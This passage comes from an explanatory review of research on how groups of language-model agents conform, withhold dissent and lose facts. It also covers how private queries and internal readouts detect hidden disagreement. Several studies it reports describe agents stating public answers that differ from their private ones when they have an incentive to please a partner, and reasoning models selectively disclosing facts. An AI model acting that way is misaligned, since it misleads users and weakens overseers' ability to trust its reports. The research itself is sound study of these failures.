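Agents do conform, but a simple count of changed answers greatly overstates how much, because 55% of the answers that changed when agents saw the others' bare answers also changed when the same agents reconsidered alone. Conformity corrected slightly more answers than it spoiled, so it wasn't mainly harmful. Persuasion through reasoning did no better, correcting 146 answers and spoiling 166, which is roughly even.

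One explanation is that agents find it hard to tell good reasoning from bad. In a further test, Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, then showed an agent a wrong answer from one other agent. GPT-4o adopted the bare answer 64.4% of the time and the same answer with a plausible wrong explanation 87.0% of the time. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model, the figures were 20.0% and 37.2%. So if an agent in the drug case gives a reason for withdrawing its warning, the patient still can't assume that the reason is sound.

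Whether following the others helps depends heavily on how many of them are right. In another controlled test, a lone correct agent rarely persuaded the others. Agents who saw answers from four others ended up with the correct answer 5.6% of the time when none of the four had it, 14.0% when one did, 61.2% when two did and 89.2% when three did.

Across all 4,900 questions, a majority vote was right 76.22% of the time in the first round. That rose to 77.35% whether the agents reconsidered alone or read one another's reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning changed the majority's answer from wrong to right on 107 questions and from right to wrong on 107 others.

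Models differ widely in how often they change their answers when asked again alone. On the disputed questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. So if a group of Qwen3-Plus agents moves from a 3–2 split to unanimity, the changes may have little to do with what the agents told one another. The rate also depends on how the request is worded. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

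### Where discussion helps

Groups do gain from discussion in some settings. In Estornell and Liu's own tests, ordinary debate beat a single model in 15 of 16 comparisons, and it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on arithmetic from 53% to 88%. The single model had only one try, though, so some of the gain may come from having several tries. Du and colleagues compared debate with a majority vote on arithmetic, and debate was clearly more accurate. The advantage is less consistent across a wider range of tasks. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks and found that none reliably beat simpler single-agent methods.

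The decision rule can also make discussion useful. Kaesberg and colleagues compared three consensus rules with four kinds of vote, and changed nothing else. In a simple vote, each agent picks one answer. In the others, it ranks the answers, divides 25 points among them, or approves as many as it likes. Approval voting worked badly because the agents were so agreeable that they often approved every answer, and 59% of discussions ended without a decision.

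On a difficult knowledge test, groups of small Llama 3 agents scored 36.0% under consensus rules and 31.1% under voting rules, while a single agent that reasoned step by step scored 32.2%. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that the need to agree makes agents check one another's facts. Consensus rules also did better on reading questions that the text did not answer, and unanimity, the strictest rule, did best. One agent that notices the answer is missing can stop the others from inventing one. Voting was better for most reasoning tasks, perhaps because it let the agents explore several lines of thought.

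By default, the agents in this experiment spoke in turn, and those after the first mostly polished its solution instead of proposing their own. When Kaesberg and colleagues had every agent write its own solution first, accuracy on questions that need several steps of reasoning rose by about 3 points. It rose by 7.4 points when the agents saw only one another's solutions from the previous round instead of talking freely. When the agents could exchange reasoning but not final answers, their answers became more alike and accuracy fell by 6.4 points. Longer discussion before a vote also tended to lower accuracy slightly.

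### Facts that only one agent has

In the experiments so far, all the agents had the same information. The best argument for discussion is that agents may know different things, as did the two agents who each knew half of what makes a pair of drugs dangerous. Psychologists study this situation with the hidden profile task, in which the shared facts favour a wrong option and facts known only to individual members reveal the right one.

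In an example from *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026), four agents must decide whether to evacuate people to West City, East Town or North Hill. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, where hotels are ready with supplies, and that a tunnel leads to East Town, which has shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school with little privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked its walking trails, though there is also a driveway. On these facts, North Hill is the worst choice.

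Each agent also has one fact of its own:

- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

Together, the first two facts mean that the bridge will flood, and the last two mean that the tunnel is probably unusable, which leaves North Hill. Each fact means little on its own, so an agent that knows only about the truck may see no reason to mention it.

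On three tasks of this kind, GPT-4.1 agents chose the right option 0.8% of the time before discussion and 23.3% after it, while agents that had all the facts from the start chose it 73.3% of the time. People showed a similar pattern, choosing correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion, 38.5% after it and 60.4% with all the facts.

The researchers then built HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks, and tested 15 models. Groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1%. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved when given all the facts and usually failed when given only their own share. The averages therefore describe performance on deliberately difficult tasks rather than everyday questions.

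Li and colleagues used the first three tasks to find out where the discussions went wrong. When every agent had to disclose all its facts at the start, GPT-4.1 groups were right 96.7% of the time, so they could combine the facts once they had them. When the agents were merely told to share everything, accuracy was only 46.7%. Adding an agent that summarised the discussion after each round did not help, which makes sense if the decisive facts never came up. Telling one of the four agents to dissent raised accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, but with two dissenters it was only 34.2%.

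More recent models can do much better. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which groups of four agents voted between two options in scenarios such as hiring, investing or buying property, with 400 episodes for each model. Groups of Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, gave the right option a majority in about 85% of episodes. The other models did so in between 17% and 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time.

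Most of these groups chose the right option less often than a coin toss would have, because the facts they shared favored the wrong option and discussion did not correct the error. The results for Mythos 5 show that this problem isn't a fixed limit of language models, but its groups still failed in about one episode in seven, on decisions that one fully informed agent almost always got right.

### Trusting a lone dissenter

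Anthropic points out that giving more weight to anyone who disagrees with the group is risky, because a lone source may also be wrong or dishonest. In a separate test, an agent had to make decisions, such as which of two routes to take, from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but it could notice that some reports contradicted others. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%.

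An agent that trusts lone sources more would do better on hidden profile tasks and worse with the lying scout. Hao and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they prompted the most conformist agents to be more independent. The agents then adopted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and accuracy did not measurably improve.

Still, Mythos 5 did well on both of Anthropic's tests, so a model can get better at judging when to trust a lone source. Anthropic notes that people rely on institutions for this as well as their own judgement. Courts discount witnesses who have an interest in the case but still protect a lone witness, and a reputation for honesty takes time to earn. Agents have few such institutions so far.

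### Why the first round matters to the user

After the dissenting agents switch, only the first-round answers can show the user that they disagreed. The system has to collect these answers before any agent sees another's work, because when agents speak in turn, the second agent's opening answer may already be a response to the first's.

First-round answers contain some noise, since GPT-4o changed 37% of its answers without any outside influence. A system could ask each agent to reconsider alone before the discussion starts. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, this improved accuracy as much as an exchange of reasoning did and used far fewer tokens. If an agent kept a warning after reconsidering alone but dropped it after seeing the other agents' answers, the user would have good reason to ask why.

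In a hidden profile task, even the first-round votes can mislead. The GPT-4.1 agents began with almost no correct answers, so their votes would have shown hardly any support for the right option. The useful information was in facts known to only one agent each. In the patient example, such a fact could be one agent's remark that the first drug slows the liver, even if that agent had answered "safe" from the beginning.

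## Experiments comparing public and private answers

When the two cautious agents in the drug case publicly switch to "safe", their private answers may or may not have changed. The transcript looks the same either way, so researchers ask each agent again in a separate call and hide its reply from the other agents.

Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) ran an early comparison of public and private answers in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*. They gave GPT-3.5 agents national personas, had them discuss international relations in groups of five, and questioned each agent alone before and after the discussion. Some agents agreed with the group during the discussion but returned to their original opinion in private. After a debate, 15.6% of the private opinions matched neither the agent's earlier opinion nor anything said in the debate, so a private answer can also be partly noise.

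### Whether the audience matters

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) varied only who would see a model's vote. They told the model that it preferred one of two fruits for decorating a room and that other participants preferred the second, then asked it to vote. Four of six models switched to the others' choice more often when the group would see each vote by name than when the ballot was anonymous. Names on the ballot give a model no information about which fruit is better, so the extra switches are hard to explain as learning from the others.

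Public and private answers differ more often when an agent has a reason to agree. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) paired agents in roles such as a junior researcher and a senior academic who must decide whether to submit a manuscript. One agent gave both a public answer and an off-the-record answer at every turn. The two answers differed about 3% of the time at baseline and roughly 40% of the time when the agent had something to gain from pleasing its partner. With that incentive, the rate was about 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and over 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

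In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) had 20 agents discuss a policy that 16 of them privately opposed. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of these opponents made neutral or supportive statements in public. But YS had written the private opposition into their prompts, along with a wish to fit in. After YS removed that wish and the claim that everyone else agreed, the rate was still 52% to 92%. The experiment shows that models can hide a view they have been given, but not that they form views and then hide them.

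An agent that checks drug interactions has little reason to be tactful, unlike one discussing office politics or career worries. Experiments on questions with a correct answer are therefore more relevant to users of such a system.

### When a correct minority can grow

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared public and private answers to such questions in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*. They also built a mathematical model of when discussion can correct a group whose majority starts out wrong.

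In the model, each agent has a private answer and sees what the others stated in the previous round. If most of them disagree with its private answer, the agent does one of two things:

- With probability *c*, the withholding rate, it states the majority's answer. It then adopts that answer in private too with probability *a*, the internalization rate.
- Otherwise it states its own answer. It may then reconsider, and the more of the others disagree with it, the likelier this is.

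Suppose that an agent who sees nothing but disagreement reconsiders with probability ρ and ends up with the correct answer with probability *r*. The net correction rate γ is the rate of corrections minus the rate of new errors:

γ = ρ*r* − ρ(1 − *r*) = ρ(2*r* − 1)

If nearly everyone in a large group is wrong and a small share *Z* privately has the right answer, all of these correct agents face a wrong majority. A share *c* of them state the wrong answer, and a share *a* of those come to believe it, so the correct minority shrinks by *caZ*.

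The remaining (1 − *c*)*Z* state the right answer. They see only disagreement, so ρ(1 − *r*) of them reconsider and end up wrong. But their statements also reach the wrong agents, who reconsider in proportion to the dissent they see, and ρ*r*(1 − *c*)*Z* of them switch to the right answer. The gain minus the loss is (1 − *c*)γ*Z*, so after one round

*Z*(next) = *Z* × [1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)γ].

(This leaves out the one-round delay before others react, which affects the speed of the change but not its direction.) The correct minority grows only if (1 − *c*)γ is larger than *ca*. Moving the terms with *c* to one side gives γ > *c*(γ + *a*), so the withholding rate has to stay below

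*c*\* = γ / (γ + *a*).

With *a* = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the critical rate is about 0.55. Suppose 100 agents in a much larger group have the right answer. If *c* is 0.4, 40 of them state the majority's answer and 20 of those adopt it. The other 60 speak up and gain a net 36 agents, so the minority grows to 116 and the right answer keeps spreading in later rounds. If *c* is 0.7, 35 agents adopt the wrong answer and the 30 who speak up gain only 18, so the minority shrinks to 83 and the right answer dies out over later rounds.

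If *a* is zero, *c*\* is 1, because agents who stay quiet but keep their answer can still speak up later, so they don't trap the group. If γ is zero or negative, even complete openness doesn't help, because reconsidering produces at least as many errors as corrections. The threshold applies only to groups that start out wrong. When γ is positive, a group that already agrees on the right answer keeps it at any withholding rate.

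### Tests of the model

To estimate these rates, Mansuri and colleagues made two calls to each agent in every round, one for its public answer and one for its private answer. Both calls contained the same notes and the other agents' latest answers, but in the private call the researchers added a promise that nobody in the group would see the reply. They used separate calls because a model that has just given a public answer tends to give a matching private one.

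The paper's definition of withholding includes every round in which an agent that had privately disagreed with the majority went on to state the majority's answer, even if the agent had meanwhile found the majority's evidence convincing. Only a share *c*(1 − *a*) stated the majority's answer while still giving a different one in private.

The main test was a hidden profile task in which five agents compared two job candidates over three rounds. It was run with nine models, from GPT-4o-mini to the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, under three conditions. Agents were told to answer honestly even if they contradicted everyone else, given no extra instruction, or told that the team valued agreement and would evaluate them on cohesion as well as correctness.

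Agents withheld their answers more often as the pressure to agree increased. The gain from discussion, measured as the accuracy of the final majority minus that of the first-round majority, shrank as a group's withholding rate rose relative to its own critical rate, as the model predicts. The same pattern appeared on HiddenBench and on MedEInst, a set of medical diagnoses. The pattern was unclear on MuSiQue, which requires agents to combine facts from several documents. Agents who faced dissent on MuSiQue changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones, so the critical rate was zero.

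Agents withheld least on HiddenBench, where each private fact rules out one option and so gives the agent holding it a clear reason to object. They withheld most on MedEInst, where most private facts are neutral and even the crucial one seems weak compared with the shared case description. An agent with a vague worry about two drugs may therefore be more likely to drop it than one that can name a specific interaction.

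A correlation between withholding and smaller gains could have other causes, so the researchers also set *c* directly in four models. When they replaced every public answer with the majority's answer (*c* = 1), the gain from discussion nearly vanished. When they published the private answers instead (*c* = 0), the gain rose only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answer in public and in private, so few dissenting answers had been hidden.

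Models that reason before they answer withheld less, but they adopted the majority's answer in private more often. These private changes lowered their critical rate so much that their withholding rate stayed above it under all three instructions. Six models were also run with reasoning off or at its minimum, and all six gained more from discussion that way. Reasoning models tended to disclose facts that supported their own answer and withhold those that pointed to the correct one. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, disclosed more of the decisive facts and gained more from discussion.

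The model is better at ranking groups than at predicting which ones will fail. Groups with a wrong first-round majority recovered more often than it predicted, typically because an agent disclosed a decisive fact, which the equations don't account for. The model also assumes that agents reconsider in proportion to the dissent they see, but this held in only a minority of settings. The agents exchanged short answers and single facts, not arguments, so the rates may differ in an ordinary debate.

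### Reading a premise that nobody states

A private answer is still something the agent chooses to output. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) examined the model's internal activity instead. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. The model uses the last list to compute a score for every possible next word or part of a word. A readout converts an earlier layer's numbers into the same kind of scores, which gives a rough idea of which words the model is ready to output at that point.

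The simplest readout, the logit lens, applies the model's final scoring step directly to an earlier layer. Ni and Zou mainly used the Jacobian lens, which first adjusts the earlier layer's numbers for the average effect of the layers in between. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced this lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes the lens's target as information that a model does not output but could if asked.

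Ni and Zou first tried a readout of an agent's own answers to multiple-choice questions. To check it, they had a coordinator order the agent to report a particular letter regardless of its own answer. The readout ranked the agent's own letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases, so it missed disagreement that was certainly there.

They then tested questions with an unstated intermediate step. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is, an agent has to identify the country as Spain and then recall that its capital is Madrid, but nobody in the conversation mentions Spain. After the agent has answered "Madrid" alone, three scripted peers all say "Rome", and the agent answers again. If it now says "Rome", the researchers check whether "Spain" still ranks high in the readout.

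For each model, Ni and Zou used one set of facts to choose the layers, question types and hypotheses, then pre-registered these choices before collecting results on another set. The score is how often the original premise ("Spain") appears among the 100 highest-ranked words, minus how often an unrelated premise does. The table gives this score for agents that gave in, along with the results of a second version of the tests that hid the agent's earlier answer from it.

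| Model | Gave in | Premise score | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Premise score, earlier answer hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, agents that stated the majority's answer still clearly represented the premise of their original answer. Llama did so only when the prompt left out its earlier answer. Leaving out the earlier answer also made the smaller Qwen model switch to the majority's answer more often, on 89% of questions rather than 8%, so whether an agent keeps a minority answer can depend on whether the prompt repeats it.

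The readout is limited evidence of dissent because it shows that the agent still represents the original premise, not that it believes the original answer. The premise was present even when the earlier answer was not in view, so the agent can work it out again from the question. A person who has been talked into "Rome" might still think of Spain on reading "Sagrada Familia". Agents that adopted their peers' answer also represented the premise behind it, with scores of 0.40, 0.16 and 0.21 in the Qwen and Gemma models.

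If the premise still influences agents that have given in, strengthening it should bring back their original answer. Ni and Zou tested this by adding the direction for the premise, such as "Spain", to these agents' internal activity. At the most effective strength, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of trials with the smaller Qwen model and 19% with the larger, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated premise. It had no such effect in Gemma or Llama.

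A low premise score is even harder to interpret, because an agent that knows what it has to say may not work out its own answer. In another control, a coordinator required every agent to state the wrong answer whatever it believed. The premise score fell to 0.25 in the smaller Qwen model and to 0.04 or less in the others, compared with 0.48 to 0.79 when agents answered alone. A missing premise therefore does not show that the peers persuaded the agent.

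The experiment also does not show how common silent dissent is in real discussions, because the peers followed a script. When Ni and Zou let three copies of each model debate freely, only Llama had enough agents switch from a correct answer to a wrong one for analysis. These 29 agents had a premise score of 0.20. Ni and Zou also took votes based on the readouts. For all four models, these votes were slightly less accurate in the first round of discussion than votes based on the stated answers.

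### What each method can detect

A private query tests whether an agent answers differently when the other agents cannot see its reply. It returns a complete answer, can include a request for a reason, and works with any model that a developer can call. The readout does not depend on the agent answering candidly, but it requires access to the model's internals, which developers do not have for most commercial models. It also worked only on facts the model reliably knew, which made up between 3% and 9% of the collection, and it recovers a premise instead of an answer.

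The two methods could give different results for the same agent. If an agent answers "Rome" both publicly and privately while "Spain" stays active internally, a private query would classify it as persuaded, but a readout would classify it as a silent dissenter. Neither experiment tested how often this happens.

Neither team claims to have found what an agent really believes. Mansuri and colleagues treat the private answer as a measurement, defined by how they collect it. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues say that off-the-record answers give no privileged access to a model's beliefs.

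### Whether private answers deserve more trust

Showing users the agents' private answers can expose them to a false answer more often than showing them the discussion. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds while three of them kept asserting the same false answer. After hearing it, the other agents gave the false answer in private 51.6% of the time but endorsed it in the discussion only 19.7% of the time. In the discussion, they mostly hedged or ignored the claim.

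When Huang and colleagues asked again, this time explicitly for each agent's own view, the agents kept 86.4% of their false answers. This suggests that they weren't only reporting what the group seemed to think. Agents that gave the true answer in private rejected the false claim in 61.9% of their turns, but those that gave the false answer in private endorsed it in only 34.3%, so the gap between public and private answers doesn't arise merely because agents could chat without stating an answer. Unlike in the other experiments, the pressure came from a persistent minority. In research on people, majorities mainly change what others say in public, while minorities have more effect on what others think in private.

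A private query hides an agent's reply from the other agents, but it usually still shows the agent what they said. Seeing their answers can be enough to change its own. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, showed six small open models a wrong answer, repeated six times and attributed to nobody. The models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when the researchers only asked them to double-check. The effect also depends on the type of question. According to *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), a group that unanimously gave a wrong answer made models give up 22.8% of their correct multiple-choice answers, but 71.0% of their correct answers when they had to recall a fact without options.

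An agent's public and private answers can also differ by chance. When Hao and colleagues sent GPT-4o the same graduate-level science questions three times, with no information about other agents, two replies to the same question differed 22.4% of the time. If an agent says "safe" in public and "not safe" in private, a developer can't tell whether the audience caused the difference without knowing how often two identical queries would get different answers.

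Private answers are not generally more reliable than public ones. When an agent's private and public answers differ, the answer is unstable or depends on who will see it, and either gives the user reason to trust the stated consensus less.

### A private query as a dissent channel

A system could still let agents register dissent by passing their private answers on to the user. This would add a moderate number of model calls. Five agents that discuss a question for three rounds need 20 calls. Querying each agent privately after every round would add 15, and doing so only after the last round would add five.

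Whether showing the patient the agents' private answers adds anything to the public ones depends on the model. With agents like GPT-4o-mini, it could reveal warnings that the public answers leave out. With the three other models in the forced-answer test, the private answers would mostly repeat the public ones, and the patient would see "safe" from all five agents in both sets.

The most informative record combines private answers with first-round answers. If an agent begins with "not safe", ends with "safe" in public and still answers "not safe" in private, the patient should hear about the warning, because the unanimous result is probably a false consensus. If the private answer has also changed to "safe", the agent may have responded to a good argument or merely to the repetition of that word. Querying the agent again with any new facts but without the others' answers could help distinguish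 these cases. Huang and colleagues recommend recording private answers in every round, since about 80% of the eventual damage in their groups had occurred by the fourth round.

The wording of the query matters because agents adjust their answers to who they think will read them. YS told agents that nobody else could see their reply, which would be false if the system then showed it to a user. Mansuri and colleagues promised only that the other agents would not see it, which would still be true if a user did. But an agent that knows a patient will read its reply might change it to please the patient instead of the group, and none of these experiments tested that.

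## Audits of what voting and summaries discard

Even if the two cautious agents in the drug case stand by their warning to the end, the vote or the synthesizer can still drop it. To find out how often this happens, researchers compare the agents' logged answers with the system's output. Pitre and colleagues classified only failed discussions. Other audits also include successful runs, so researchers can estimate how often a system loses a correct answer.

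### Correct minorities in medical logs

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, built an audit called MedAgentAudit for systems that imitate a team of doctors. They applied it to six designs:

- In ColaCare and MedAgents, a synthesizer combines the specialists' analyses and the specialists review the result. This repeats until they agree or run out of rounds.
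- In MAC, general medical experts debate until a supervisor decides that they agree.
- In ReConcile, agents read one another's answers and then vote, with more confident votes counting for more.
- MDAgents gives easy questions to one agent, harder ones to a panel, and the hardest to several teams in sequence.
- In HealthcareAgent, safety reviewers check a preliminary analysis for ethical problems, emergencies and medical errors before one agent writes the answer.

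Zhu and colleagues first worked out what goes wrong in such systems. They collected 3,600 logs, had GPT-5.2 label the errors in 720 of them, and asked two clinical experts to merge the labels into ten types of failure. Two experts then read another 360 logs and found no failures outside those ten types.

In the audit, each system answered 100 questions from each of six medical datasets with each of four models, for a total of 14,400 cases across all systems. Half of the datasets included images such as scans. A separate agent running on Gemini 3 Flash read the logs at fixed points and flagged failures without affecting the run.

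The auditor found that the final steps suppressed a correct minority answer in 5.11% of cases. In one of these, the agents had to judge from a scan whether the brain's fluid-filled ventricles were enlarged. The radiology agent correctly identified them as enlarged, but two others read them as normal, and the synthesizer kept the majority's answer. A doctor who saw only that answer would have had no reason to recheck the scan.

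In 5.48% of cases, the system ignored contradictions in the agents' reasoning. In one case, three specialists chose the same option but relied on incompatible rules for using lymph nodes to stage cancer, and the synthesizer dismissed the conflict as a difference in terminology. Reporting a 3 to 0 vote would have been accurate but would have hidden the disagreement.

The most common failure at this stage was authority bias, which occurred in 28.76% of cases. The auditor flagged it when a system accepted an answer because of an agent's role instead of checking the image or the case text. Authority bias can also favour a minority answer. In a case about a pelvic CT scan, two specialists kept one answer, but the synthesizer followed the agent labelled "Radiology", which had given another. Every agent within a system ran on the same model, so the label was weak evidence that this agent was better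 at interpreting scans than the others.

### What the 5.11% counts

The 5.11% is a share of all audited cases, whether or not the agents disagreed. A case counts only if a minority gave the correct answer and the synthesis or decision step kept a wrong majority answer. Correct answers that the agents had already abandoned during discussion and wrong minority answers don't count. Users therefore can't infer from this figure how likely a dissenting agent is to be right.

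Suppression was more frequent in later rounds, rising from 3.75% when a synthesizer first combined the answers to between 17% and 19% at the synthesis and decision steps of the second and third rounds. Several of the systems start another round only if the agents still disagree, so a larger share of the cases in later rounds are contested. The increase therefore does not show that synthesizers get worse as a discussion goes on.

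The auditor also makes mistakes. For each type of failure, three medical experts checked 20 cases it had flagged and 20 it had not, 400 in all. A majority of the experts judged 48 of the 200 flags to be false alarms and found failures in six of the 200 unflagged cases. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the auditor is slightly stricter than a human reviewer and rarely misses a failure.

Missed failures matter more in the full audit than in this balanced sample because unflagged cases are far more common there. Suppose the average error rates across all ten failures also hold for minority suppression. Out of 1,000 cases, the auditor would flag 51, of which about 12 would be false alarms. It would also miss a failure in 3% of the other 949, or about 28 cases. The true rate would then be about 6.7%, which is higher than the reported figure.

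Six misses are too few for a precise estimate, and the experts often disagreed with one another. These systems appear to have discarded a correct minority answer in one in 25 to one in 15 cases.

### How often the losing side is right

Only questions on which agents disagree can show how often a dissenting agent is right. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) examined only such questions, using three agents from different companies: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents also had different roles, such as a rigorous auditor and an intuitive challenger. They answered alone, debated for two rounds and then voted.

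On 1,754 questions from six benchmarks, 686 votes (39.1%) split 2 to 1. The minority was right in 175 of these (25.5%), or 10.0% of all questions. That is about twice the share that Zhu and colleagues found, though the models, roles and questions differed. The majority vote was right on 74.3% of all questions, and a perfect method for choosing between the two sides would have raised this to 84.3%.

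The minority's accuracy depended heavily on the type of question. It was right in 47.0% of the splits on a test of common sense, but in only 14.0% on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to. On WinoGrande, a 2-to-1 vote after a debate was about as reliable as a 3-to-0 vote. WinoGrande questions have only two options, so the published counts imply that the majority was right on 129 of 150 split questions (86%) and on 152 of 182 unanimous ones (84%).

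He and colleagues then tried to predict from the debate logs which votes to overturn. They described each split with 22 features. Some recorded how the agents had behaved, such as how often they endorsed each side's reasoning and whether the minority kept its position. Others recorded how the answers had changed between rounds. The last eight came from GPT-4o, which assessed the reasoning without access to the correct answer, for example by noting whether the minority had found an error in the majority's logic.

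A program called LightGBM learned to combine these features by training on splits with known answers. It builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and outputs a probability that the minority is right. The system overturns the vote only if this probability exceeds a threshold, which He and colleagues set separately for each benchmark. They required each threshold to preserve at least 95% of the correct majority answers.

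If the system makes *C* correct changes and *W* wrong ones on *N* questions, the net gain in accuracy is (*C* − *W*)/*N*. The table compares four ways of handling the 686 splits.

| Method | Votes overturned | Correct changes | Wrong changes | Net gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always side with the minority | 686 | 175 | 511 | −19.16 |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 164 | 70 | 94 | −1.37 |
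| Logistic regression (a simpler classifier) | 36 | 24 | 12 | +0.68 |
| LightGBM classifier | 48 | 39 | 9 | +1.71 |

Changing answers helps overall only if a change is more likely to correct an answer than to spoil one. The GPT-4o judge had some ability to spot correct minorities, since 42.7% of its changes were right, compared with 25.5% for always siding with the minority. But fewer than half of its changes were right, so they did more harm than good.

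He and colleagues attribute this to knowledge gaps that GPT-4o shares with the debating agents. That is plausible, but the comparison also put the judge at a disadvantage. The classifier was trained on questions with known answers and acted only when its estimate was high, while the judge had no such examples or threshold. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a stronger judge might do better. The classifier still gained 1.43 points without the eight features from GPT-4o, so most of its success came from how the agents had behaved.

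The 1.71-point gain is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same predictions they then scored. With one threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain was at most 1.08 points. Nearly a third of the correct changes were on grade-school maths, where the classifier overturned 11 votes and was right every time. In such problems, it is easy to see in the log when a minority points out an arithmetic error.

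Even with the classifier, the system discarded 136 of the 175 correct minority answers. Users could find these only if the system showed them how the agents split. But a user who always sided with the lone agent would be wrong about three times out of four, so a minority answer is a reason to check the question rather than to adopt that answer.

### Facts that drop out of the discussion

A written answer is harder to audit than a vote. A vote leaves a count that an auditor can compare with the output, but for a written answer the auditor must first establish which facts and arguments it could have included. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) solved this by giving the agents the facts. Their method, DelibTrace, breaks the background of a question into short statements, marks those whose omission could change the judgement, and tracks which ones remain after a discussion.

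The study used 710 ethical disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,044 questions based on news articles. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position, "yes" or "no". After each of three rounds, another model checked which facts still appeared in the agents' latest messages.

By the third round, groups of GPT-4.1 agents had lost more than half of the critical facts, and up to 72% in some set-ups. A fact counted as lost only if no agent mentioned it any more. Groups of Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5 agents lost between 22% and 38%. In a discussion of universal basic income, for example, the agents began with specific evidence and conditions and ended with general claims.

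Most of the loss came from agents reading one another's messages. On the news questions, GPT-4.1 agents lost 67.8% of the critical facts when each agent read all the others' messages, compared with 19.2% when they wrote three rounds without reading any.

Some of this loss is ordinary compression, because agents have little reason to repeat what everyone has just read. The missing facts also remain in the log, so a synthesizer could recover them if it reads every round, but not if it reads only the latest messages.

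GPT-5 judged that the surviving facts would support a misleading account of the issue in 64.5% of the ethical disputes and 58.4% of the news questions. In a separate test, Wan and colleagues selected clear-cut ethical cases that a single model had judged correctly once with all the facts. Groups reached the wrong judgement 19.2% of the time. Discussion may not have caused all of these errors, because the single model might have failed some of the cases on a second try.

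The agents' positions also converged, and the final majority matched the underlying model's answer to a direct prompt 59% to 76% of the time. Telling the agents to be stubborn kept their positions more varied but hardly affected the loss of facts. An app could therefore report a genuine 3-to-2 split even though the discussion had lost the best reasons on both sides. Mixing GPT, Gemini and Qwen agents helped somewhat. These groups kept 59.8% of the critical facts on the news questions, compared with 35.7% for groups that mixed GPT versions.

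### What written summaries leave out

A summarizer that receives every opinion may still not cover them all equally well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examined this with opinions written by people, who, unlike agents, can say whether they feel they are in a minority. The study collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes life, and used language models to summarize them. A model trained on human ratings then scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

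People who thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans got lower scores than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Opinions that a program identified as unusual in content scored 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. For randomly chosen groups of the same size, the gap was at most 0.002, so the bias against minority opinions is not due to chance.

It is also fairly small. For comparison, the average overall scores of the best and worst of the 18 models the study benchmarked differed by 0.07. The scoring model is also an imperfect measure, since its correlation with individual human ratings is only about 0.48. Even an unbiased short summary of 1,000 opinions has to leave out many unusual points.

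More surprisingly, the two kinds of minority overlapped by less than 10%. Many people who felt outnumbered held quite common views but expressed them hesitantly, which may have made them easier to overlook. Unusual opinions often came from people who did not feel outnumbered. One respondent liked tariffs because they restart conversations about race and ethnicity, an argument that a count of supporters and opponents would miss.

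Summaries can lose much more when each point comes from only one source. Krishnan (2026), in *LLM councils show groupthink*, gave three models eight strategy problems and eight writing tasks, then combined their separate answers in three ways. In the first, a fourth model blended the three answers into a new one. In the second, the models reviewed one another's answers before a chair wrote the final version. In the third, a model picked the best answer.

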